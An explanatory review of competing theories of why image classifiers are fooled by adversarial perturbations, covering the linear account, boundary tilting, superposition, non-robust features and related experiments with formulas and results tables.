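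For a linear classifier, confidence measures how far an input is beyond the decision boundary, whether or not any training example is nearby. The 99.3% for "gibbon" therefore need not mean that the altered panda resembles the gibbons in the training data. But adversarial images lie close to real ones, so a theorem about faraway inputs cannot explain why they exist. On the linear account, the two cases share a score that keeps rising in one direction, slowly when one pixel changes and steeply when all of them change together.

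Experiments with training on noise support this connection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on random noise, but changing the noise by a single step of their method still caused errors. Hein and colleagues found the same problem on CIFAR-10. Training on noise lowered confidence on noise images to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, but a search near those images raised it to 98.5%. They then trained a network on the results of such searches, which kept confidence near noise down to 11.2%. Although that network was not trained on adversarial photographs, its average confidence on them was 63.3% instead of 100%.

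The problem also occurs in networks that learn from captions instead of fixed classes. Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. Matching photographs typically score about 0.3 for a short description such as "an image of a cat", and plain noise scores about 0.25. By starting from noise and following the gradient, they produced images that scored 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom" but still looked like noise to a person. They could do the same for a string of random letters.

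## Objections to the linear account and rival geometric accounts

On the linear account, an adversarial perturbation works because thousands of tiny changes, each matched to the sign of a weight, add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, agree that the changes add up but deny that this explains why some classifiers are so easy to fool. Their evidence comes from linear classifiers, where the account should hold best.

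### Dimension

Moving each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes a linear score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score, $w^\top x$, is also a sum over $n$ pixels. If the weights and pixel values stay similar as the image grows, the score and the change both grow in proportion to $n$, so their ratio stays constant.

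They tested this on the 3s and 7s of MNIST, which they enlarged from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation, multiplying the number of pixels by 51. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary chosen to keep the training examples well away from it. It got 2.7% of test digits wrong at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of them took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.16 and 0.155 respectively, so the extra pixels hardly helped the attacker.

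Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got the opposite result: their deep networks became easier to fool when they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures by copying pixels. The two results are compatible because the terms of the score can either add up or cancel. The SVM's weights for the large digits look like an enlarged copy of its weights for the small ones. They match the strokes of a digit at either size, so the terms of the score add up just as those of the perturbation's effect do. An untrained network has random weights, so the products of weights and pixels mostly cancel. Since those weights also shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the score of a natural image stays about the same size while the effect of a matched perturbation grows as $\sqrt{n}$.

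In trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could remove this growth only with strong regularisation, a penalty that stops a classifier from fitting its training examples too closely. Tanay and Griffin had regularised their SVM enough to lower its accuracy somewhat. Tanay and Griffin's objection therefore refutes the claim that high dimension alone makes a classifier vulnerable, but not the narrower claim that extra pixels help the attacker when training does little to constrain the weights.

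A rival explanation blames high-dimensional space instead of the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about inputs whose values all lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of that space to some class, and the probability density of the class never exceeds $U$. Then the chance that a random member of the class is either misclassified or within L2 distance $\epsilon$ of a different label is at least

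$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

This holds even for a perfect classifier. A shift of 0.007 in every value of an ImageNet picture has an L2 length of about 2.7, and the formula then gives $1 - U \times 5 \times 10^{-12}$. Nearly every picture would be vulnerable unless $U$ were enormous.

For images, $U$ is enormous. Even if the pictures of a class only avoided the top thousandth of each pixel value's range, $U$ would be at least $10^{65}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the region occupied by real image classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The networks they trained still became easier to fool at higher resolution, so this theorem can't explain the increase.

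### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed a counterexample using 100-by-100-pixel images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other.

One experiment trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images from each of two classes. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The SVM classified every image correctly, including new ones. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and equal across the right half. Following the gradient from an image with a black right half turns that half grey, then white, and the label changes at mid-grey. The result is a real member of the other class, so no adversarial example has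 appeared along the way.

The counterexample shows that the 2014 derivation accounts for how far a perturbation moves the score, but not for how far the score must move to change the label. Small changes add up over the 5,000 pixels on the right, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. But the two classes differ by a full unit in each of those pixels, so each must move by 0.5 before the label changes. Tiny perturbations can flip the label only if the classifier puts weight on directions in which the classes hardly differ.

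Tanay and Griffin concede that the problem is very artificial, but it still refutes the claim of sufficiency. Goodfellow and colleagues also made the weaker claim that a simple linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, which the half-noise images do not refute.

### Visible perturbations of digits

Goodfellow and colleagues supported their linear account by fooling logistic regression on images of 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin doubt that those altered digits resemble the altered panda in any important way. The changes to the digits are easy to see, while the changes to the panda are invisible and look like fine-grained noise when amplified.

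They also dispute the claim that the digit perturbation has no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in the training data, then subtracted the average 7 from the average 3. The result closely resembles the weights of both logistic regression and their SVMs, and it is exactly the weight pattern of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average is closer. An attack on logistic regression therefore adds something like a faint average 3 and removes a faint average 7, or the reverse, so it is not surprising that the answer changes.

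But Tanay and Griffin compare a linear classifier on digits with a deep network on photographs, so both the model and the data differ. On the same digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed perturbations of about the same size to fool their most accurate linear classifier and two networks with hidden layers. Much of the visibility that Tanay and Griffin attribute to linear classifiers may therefore come from the digits.

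The linear account still doesn't predict how large a perturbation must be to change a given classifier's output. That would require explaining why training puts weight on directions in which the classes barely differ.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin fill the gap with a geometric account. Natural images occupy a thin region of the input space, and the decision boundary cuts through that region and extends beyond it. A boundary that crosses the region steeply is far from most images, but one that crosses at a shallow angle can separate the same images equally well while passing close to all of them. The dimpled-manifold model also places the boundary near the data, but it does so by bending the boundary, whereas a tilted boundary can be flat.

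The invented lender shows how this is possible. Suppose again that every applicant has spent exactly two years in the present job. The score $2x_1 + x_2 - 11$ then accepts everyone who earns at least £45,000. So does the score $2x_1 + 10x_2 - 29$, because both reduce to $2x_1 - 9$ when $x_2$ is 2. The two classifiers therefore make the same decision about every applicant the lender will ever see. But for the applicant who earns £30,000, the L2 distance to the boundary is 1.34 under the first classifier and 0.29 under the second. The second would accept this applicant with an income of about £30,600 and about 2.3 years in the job.

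To measure the effect, Tanay and Griffin start from mirror images. Let $c$ be the weights of a linear classifier, scaled to length 1, and $d(x)$ the distance from $x$ to the boundary, negative on one side and positive on the other. The mirror image of $x$ is

$$m(x) = x - 2\,d(x)\,c$$

The mirror image of an input is the nearest input whose score is equal in size and opposite in sign. Under the lender's original score, the mirror image of the refused applicant is £54,000 and 3.2 years, with a score of 3 instead of −3. Tanay and Griffin say that a classifier has no adversarial examples only if the mirror images of each class are exactly the members of the other. The half-noise images meet this condition, since the mirror image of a black half is a white half. Hardly any real data could meet it, so Tanay and Griffin also need a measure of degree.

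They take the average image of each class, $i$ and $j$. The nearest-centroid boundary lies halfway between the averages, at right angles to the line joining them, so the mirror image of $i$ is $j$. They treat this boundary as the least vulnerable one available. The deviation angle $\delta$ is the angle between another classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier. If the other boundary also passes midway between the averages, the distance from each average to it is

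$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert i - j \rVert \cos\delta$$

At 60 degrees the distance has halved, and near 90 degrees it has almost vanished.

A classifier that deviates so far could still be accurate, because tilting costs little in a direction where the data hardly vary. Call such a direction $z$, and write the weights as

$$c = \cos\theta\; z_{\perp} + \sin\theta\; z$$

where $z_\perp$ is perpendicular to $z$ and $\theta$ is the inclination towards $z$. If the data do not vary along $z$ at all, a larger $\theta$ multiplies every score by the same positive number, and no decision changes. That is the lender's case. If the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance $v_z$ along $z$ and $v_\perp$ along $z_\perp$, tilting from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes this fraction of the decisions:

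$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

Tanay and Griffin take $v_\perp = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$, so the data spread a thousand times less along $z$. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then brings it about six times closer to a typical input but changes only 0.2% of the classifications. Tilting it further, to 89.1 degrees, would bring it about 60 times closer than at the start and change about 2% of the classifications.

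### Overfitting as the cause of the tilt

The formula shows that an accurate classifier can be tilted, but not that training produces a tilted one. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its training data. They replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error rate below 2.5%. A regularised SVM ignored most of the noise images. An unregularised SVM classified every training image correctly by using chance differences between pixels, and its weights became almost perpendicular to those of the nearest-centroid classifier.

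They also trained SVMs on 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation and two common ways of rescaling the pixels beforehand. Pixelwise normalisation rescales each pixel so that all pixels vary equally across the data, and whitening does the same for each independent direction of variation. The last column of the table follows from the cosine formula and assumes a boundary midway between the averages.

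| Data and SVM | Deviation angle | Distance to the boundary, relative to nearest-centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images with 5% noise, regularised | 2.9° | 1.00 |
| Half-noise images with 5% noise, not regularised | 87.3° | 0.05 |
| Digits, strongest regularisation | 4.3° | 1.00 |
| Digits, weakest regularisation | 82.8° | 0.13 |
| Digits, pixelwise normalisation | 85.5° | 0.08 |
| Digits, whitening | 90° | close to 0 |

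With little regularisation, the perturbations for these linear classifiers were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for the panda. This answers Tanay and Griffin's own objection about visible changes, and it helps the linear account by showing that a linear classifier can produce the whole phenomenon if its decision boundary has been tilted.

For the digits, the error rate on test images was lowest at an intermediate regularisation strength. At the three weakest settings, the SVM made almost no errors on the training images but more on the test images. Tanay and Griffin conjecture that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem, and say that nobody yet knows how to regularise such networks properly.

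Their own results give a reason to doubt that overfitting is essential, if overfitting means doing worse on new data. The SVMs trained on rescaled digits were tilted further than any of the others, yet they were slightly more accurate on test images than those trained on raw pixels (1.2% error against 1.5%). After whitening, a change of about $10^{-18}$ was enough to alter the label, partly because of rounding errors in directions that should not have varied. Similarly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training a network after its training loss had stopped falling could improve test accuracy while severely damaging its resistance to attack.

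A neural network's boundary can also tilt for a simpler reason. The SVM's weights never tilted in directions where the digits do not vary, because there is nothing to overfit there. A network starts with random weights, and training leaves them largely unchanged in those directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in a low-dimensional linear subspace have adversarial perturbations perpendicular to that subspace.

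If tilting is the problem, adversarial training should reduce it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it does, and that adversarial perturbations computed for the resulting networks therefore stay closer to natural images. The geometry of tilting is proved for linear classifiers. In networks, random starting weights seem to explain tilting at least as well as overfitting does.

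### Counting linear regions

Tanay and Griffin questioned whether linear behaviour is enough to explain adversarial examples. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether networks behave linearly. Their algorithm finds every point at which a straight line through the input space enters a new linear region of a ReLU network. It does not sample the line at intervals, so it cannot miss a region.

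They ran it on lines from test images to copies that the fast gradient sign method had altered enough to change the label. The lines crossed many regions, whereas each would have stayed in one if the network were linear over the whole step. In one set of results for networks with ordinary training, the lines crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as lines in random directions, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. So the network is, if anything, less linear in the direction that the linear account singles out than in most others.

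This refutes the strictest form of the account, in which the original image and its altered copy share a linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise that the argument doesn't require a shared region, because a network could behave almost linearly across a hundred regions if its gradient hardly changed from one to the next. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line between the two images. The average error exceeded 250%, so the original gradient poorly predicted the network's behaviour over the whole step.

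Even that result leaves part of the linear account intact. A gradient that grew to three and a half times its original length without changing direction would count as an error of 250%, yet it would make the attack work better than predicted. An attack needs its changes to the image to keep moving the score in the same direction, but not at a constant rate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the average length of the gradient closely predicted how vulnerable their networks were, which would be strange if the gradient at the original image were irrelevant. The first result comes from individual lines and the second from whole data sets. Together they suggest that the linear approximation is good for ranking networks by vulnerability but predicts single attacks badly.

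Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the same change in input crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in adversarially trained networks. This is awkward for the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear", since the resistant networks were more linear. But a linear function can be steep or nearly flat. A small perturbation is dangerous when the score is steep in a direction that should not matter, whether or not the slope is constant.

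### Interference between stored features

A more recent account explains why a network might be steep in such directions. Here a "feature" is a property that the network represents internally, such as stripes or the French language, rather than an entry in the input. Many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 100 outputs has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues described this arrangement, called superposition, in 2022, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews it.

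Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ the strength with which an input activates it. The layer's output $h$ is the sum of all $a_i v_i$. Reading feature $j$ along its own direction gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The last term is interference from the other features. Most features are absent from any natural input, so the interference is usually small, and the network can learn to ignore readings below some threshold.

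Suppose a layer has 100 outputs, each representing a different feature. The layer also represents one more feature, "gibbon", by adding 0.1 to every output, which is a direction of length 1. A natural picture that fully activates three other features produces a false gibbon reading of 0.3, which a threshold can remove. An attacker who activates all 100 features by 0.1 produces a reading of 1. The layer's output is then identical to the output for a real gibbon, so later layers process both in the same way.

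Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) describe *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* as a refinement of the linear account. They constructed a task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the true class is the one with the most total evidence, so the true class of an altered input is always known. Their network compresses the evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ numbers and computes the class scores from those. Both steps are linear, so the whole network is a linear classifier. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with 100 features in place of thousands of pixels.

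The L2 perturbation that most favours class $B$ over class $A$ is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_B - w_A)$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights of the first step and $w_A$ and $w_B$ those that produce the two scores. Attacks found by following gradients matched this formula closely, with a cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. That says little about superposition, because the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the best L2 attack on any linear network follows it. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not make superposition the source of the vulnerability.

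The control experiments are better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network gave every class its own direction, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Evidence for a third class then does not affect the choice between $A$ and $B$, so an attacker can change the answer only by changing which class really has more evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, resistance to attack fell steadily. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

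These results are consistent with Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images, where the SVM could give the irrelevant half of the picture zero weight. A network with too few dimensions cannot do this for every irrelevant input, however well it is trained. Superposition therefore explains why irrelevant inputs get nonzero weight, which the 2014 derivation did not explain.

It also gives a condition for attacks to transfer between networks. The best perturbation depends only on the angles and lengths of the feature directions, so two networks that arrange them alike are vulnerable to the same attacks. With statistically independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the inputs followed a single overall pattern of correlation, the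 networks arranged the classes almost identically, and 98% transferred.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when the features are rarer in the data. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how often the features were present from 100% to 10% of the time, and measured how much a small perturbation increased the reconstruction error. Networks that stored more features were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where features shared dimensions in opposite pairs, so each feature interfered with only one other.

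Making features rarer also changes the data used to test the network. Gorton and Lewis therefore reversed the experiment, keeping the data fixed and training the networks adversarially. The networks then stored fewer features, and the ordinary networks in their study had about twice as much interference as the resistant ones. However, many adversarially trained networks were more resistant than the number of features they stored would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter too.

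### Superposition in image classifiers

An attacker can set the features almost directly in these small networks, but an attacker on an image classifier controls pixels, which many nonlinear layers separate from the features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack exploits interference at each layer in turn. That would restore a linear explanation for each step inside the network without requiring the whole network to be linear, so counting linear regions cannot refute this explanation.

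Stevinson and colleagues looked for interference in vision transformers after narrowing the layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation moved each class score and compared these shifts with the overlaps between the class directions in the final layer. They excluded the original and target classes, whose scores the attack moves by design.

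| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correlation | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy without attack | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, correlation | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy without attack | 66.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |

An attack that changed an image's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The test itself may produce part of this trend, because every class score depends on the same few numbers. When there are only two of them, moving the image from "truck" towards "car" largely determines how the other scores change.

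The wider networks are a greater problem for the interference account. The correlation on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.16 once there was a dimension for every class, but Shi and colleagues report that resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat across the widths. If interference between the class directions were the main weakness, removing most of it should have increased resistance. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. They also found that heavier weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, made the networks use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Tanay and Griffin's SVMs became more resistant to attack with more regularisation, so regularisation may reduce tilting but increase interference.

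For ordinary image networks, Gorton and Lewis had to rely on indirect measures. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network ResNet18 that differed in their resistance to attack. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's output from a few active entries in a long list of candidate features. The outputs of the more resistant versions were easier to reconstruct, and Gorton and Lewis inferred that these versions contain less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a resistant network might discard detail, which would make its outputs easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap.

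In the last stage of the network, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the single-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the idea that strong attacks activate many interfering features, but the single-step method also fools many networks, apparently without needing such an increase.

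Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asks why adversarial training should make a network store fewer features. He gave small reconstruction networks 30 high-amplitude features and 70 low-amplitude ones. The weak features stood in for non-robust features, which predict well but which a tiny perturbation can reverse. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features however rare the features were, even where ordinary networks kept all 100. This is less surprising given the size of the attack. Its length was a tenth of the average input's, or roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack could therefore swamp any weak feature, so there was little reason to store them.

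Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but computed each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity and then an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

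When networks distinguished two classes of simple images, adversarial training raised the effective number of features, at most to about double. With ten classes, it usually lowered the number, by up to 60%, although wide enough networks still gained features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network can resist attacks by adding features if it has spare capacity, but has to drop some if it is short of capacity.

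These results contradict the simple prediction that a network must reduce superposition to become resistant. They do not rule out interference as a cause of adversarial examples, because a network could store more features but arrange them so that the ones that matter for a decision overlap less. $F$ measures how evenly a network uses its features, not the angles between them.

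## Whether perturbations carry real information about the classes

Small perturbations work because classifiers put weight on directions in which the classes barely differ. In the geometric accounts, this results from overfitting, leftover random weights or too many features sharing a layer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a simpler explanation, which is that those directions help to predict the class. Faint patterns that people cannot see may be more common in photographs of cats than in other photographs. Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier uses these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them without changing anything a person would notice. If so, the altered panda may contain some real evidence for "gibbon" that people cannot see.

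### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In this theory a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data, and write the two classes as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it tends to agree with the class:

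$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees with the class after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. It predicts the class in ordinary data, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong class.

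Suppose that two independent, normally distributed patterns distinguish cats (+1) from dogs (−1), and that an attacker can shift each by up to 0.03.

| | Ear shape | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average in cats and in dogs | 1 and −1 | 0.02 and −0.02 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.01 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.69 | −0.45 |
| Weight in the most accurate classifier | 1 | 200 |

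The texture is the better predictor because it varies little within each class. In this setting, which Ilyas and colleagues analyse in general form, the most accurate classifier weights each pattern by its average divided by its variance. An average cat scores 1 from its ears and 4 from its texture. The attack lowers the ear score by 0.03 and the texture score by 6, so the classifier outputs "dog". Adversarial training weights the patterns as if each varied more than it does, which reduces the weight of faint patterns most.

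The formal definition also covers cases it should not. The lender's tilted score, $2x_1 + 10x_2 - 29$, predicts as well as income does when every applicant has two years in the job, and a small change in years can reverse its prediction. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although years in the job predict nothing. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes this kind of mixture. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows it and rely on an experiment to rule it out.

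### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a target class and altered the picture in 100 gradient steps towards that class, keeping the L2 length of the perturbation within 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by about two brightness steps. They labelled each altered picture with its target class, trained a new network on only the altered pictures, and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

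To a person, nearly all the training labels look wrong. In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each label at random from all ten classes, so the visible content of a picture gives no clue to its label. A network that learned only from that content would do no better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing.

In the other version, the target for each class was always the next class on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". The visible content therefore predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learned from it would call ordinary birds cats and get almost every test picture wrong.

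The researchers also ran both versions, with an L2 limit of 3, on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animals into nine classes. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks had learned something about real birds and cats from pictures that would all look mislabeled to a person, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class. If the perturbations had changed only something like years in the job, the new classifier would have learned that more years mean acceptance, which is useless for applicants who all have two years.

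The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, with accuracies of 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the fixed-target accuracy fell to 5.8%, and the new network assigned 65.5% of test pictures to the next class on the list. It had learned the visible content, as expected if the perturbations no longer held much information about the target.

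### Leakage and distillation

Small changes to robust features could also explain the random-target result. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Once the labels are randomised, the feature no longer predicts them, but the attack then shifts it slightly towards each picture's new label, and a network could learn from that shift. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust features. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because more complex robust features could contribute more.

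With fixed targets, the same classifier reached only 6.81%. A cat relabelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9 on the robust feature, so any network that relies on that feature is led to the wrong answer. The fixed-target result is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is lower.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace describes both results as distillation, in which one network's outputs pass on what it has learned to another.

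A network's mistakes can hold information about the classes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, suggest that a network might classify a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs, an association that also helps it recognize real frogs. They accept the word "distillation" and say that the second network receives features. I think the fixed-target version answers Wallace's objection more directly, because a rule sets every label. The labels therefore carry no information about the first network, and whatever the second network learned from it must have come through the perturbations.

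### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations without this information. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained from different random starts, to keep giving the correct label. Each step lowers

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i[\,L(f_i, x, y)\,]$$

where $L$ is the loss, $f$ the attacked network, $f_i$ the others, $y_{\text{targ}}$ the target class and $y$ the true one. If a pattern is evidence for the target class in general, it should sway the ten other networks as well, so the second term discourages it. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, allowing each value to change by up to 8/255.

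| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy after relabelled training | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| How often it gives the next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the network they were made for almost every time, but they hardly affect other networks, which also learn almost nothing about the target classes from them. Even with the standard attack, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the new network followed the perturbations more often, with 43.7% correct answers and 16.2% shifted ones. How far a network prefers non-robust features evidently depends on the attack and the training.

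Nakkiran also made a data set in which every picture is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand shifts of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is 1. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a shift of 0.01. The network resisted attack if training stopped after one pass through the data, so overfitting was to blame, as it was with Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images.

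Despite their paper's title, Engstrom and colleagues deny having claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claim that even if the bugs were fixed, attacks could still exploit patterns that predict the class. They also use Nakkiran's result to support their explanation of why attacks transfer. They had trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures, and the kinds that learned most from these pictures were also the kinds that the original perturbations fooled most often. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since networks learn little from them and they seldom fool other networks.

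### Other ways of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under more than one learning method. Besides ordinary training with labels, they tried three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning matches altered versions of the same image, masked modelling fills in hidden patches, and a diffusion model removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each method had learned.

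Li and colleagues' training pictures came from another of Ilyas and colleagues' procedures. It changes one picture until a network's internal representation of it resembles that of a second picture, then gives it the second picture's label. Using an ordinary network produces the "non-robust" version of the pictures, and using an adversarially trained network produces the "robust" version. Li and colleagues divided the accuracy from training on each version by the accuracy from training on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, and the gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

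The comparison favours the robust features because the non-robust pictures could change by an L2 length of only 0.5, while the robust ones could change without limit and came to look like their new class. A method that fills in patches without using labels is unlikely to record a faint pattern when the rest of the picture shows something else. It may have failed because the pattern was too faint for it to detect, even though the pattern predicts the class.

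A further experiment avoids much of this difficulty. Li and colleagues added non-robust features from a contrastive network to random noise, so no other object competed with the pattern. Contrastive learning on these pictures gave 60.02% accuracy, while ordinary training, which has the labels and can use any pattern that predicts them, gave only 18.71%. Attacks also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. These results are good evidence that the way a network learns affects which patterns an attack uses. They don't refute the relabelling experiment, because its networks did classify ordinary pictures.

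### Faults of a single network

Nakkiran had to construct his uninformative examples deliberately. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ask how often ordinary attacks produce them. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged the copies' class probabilities, written $\tilde{f}$. Their score compares the average for the original picture with the average for the altered one:

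$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde{f}(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde{f}(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\rho$ is its usual value for two natural pictures from the classes concerned. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' output as much as replacing the picture with a real member of the target class would. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly changed their output, and Crawford and colleagues call such examples "adversarial bugs".

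The table covers successful attacks on CIFAR-10. Its last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

| Largest change per value | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Scores below 0.10, ordinary training | Scores below 0.10, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
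| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
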